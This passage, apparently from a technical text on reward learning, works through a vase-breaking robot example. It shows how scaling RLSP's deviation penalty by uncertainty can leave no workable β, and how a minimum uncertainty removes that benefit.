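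Scaling the penalty by uncertainty adds a further risk, because a wrong model can lead RLSP to infer a wrong reward with low uncertainty, which shrinks the penalty. In the room where Ben broke three of Alice's four vases and RLSP attributed everything to one person, suppose it infers a reward of 0.2 for breaking the last vase, with an uncertainty $u$ of 0.1. The specified reward and deviation are 0.1 and 0.5, as before. In the plain sum, the total is 0.3 − 0.5β, so a β between 0.6 and 0.8 saves the vase and still gets the other three actions right. With the scaled penalty, the total is 0.3 − 0.05β. The robot then spares the vase only if β is above 6 and delivers the battery only if β is below 4, so no value of β does both.

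A designer could limit this damage by never letting $u$ fall below some minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, any β between 1.2 and 1.6 gets all four actions right. But that range is proportionally no wider than the plain sum's, so in this case the minimum removes the benefit of scaling the penalty.
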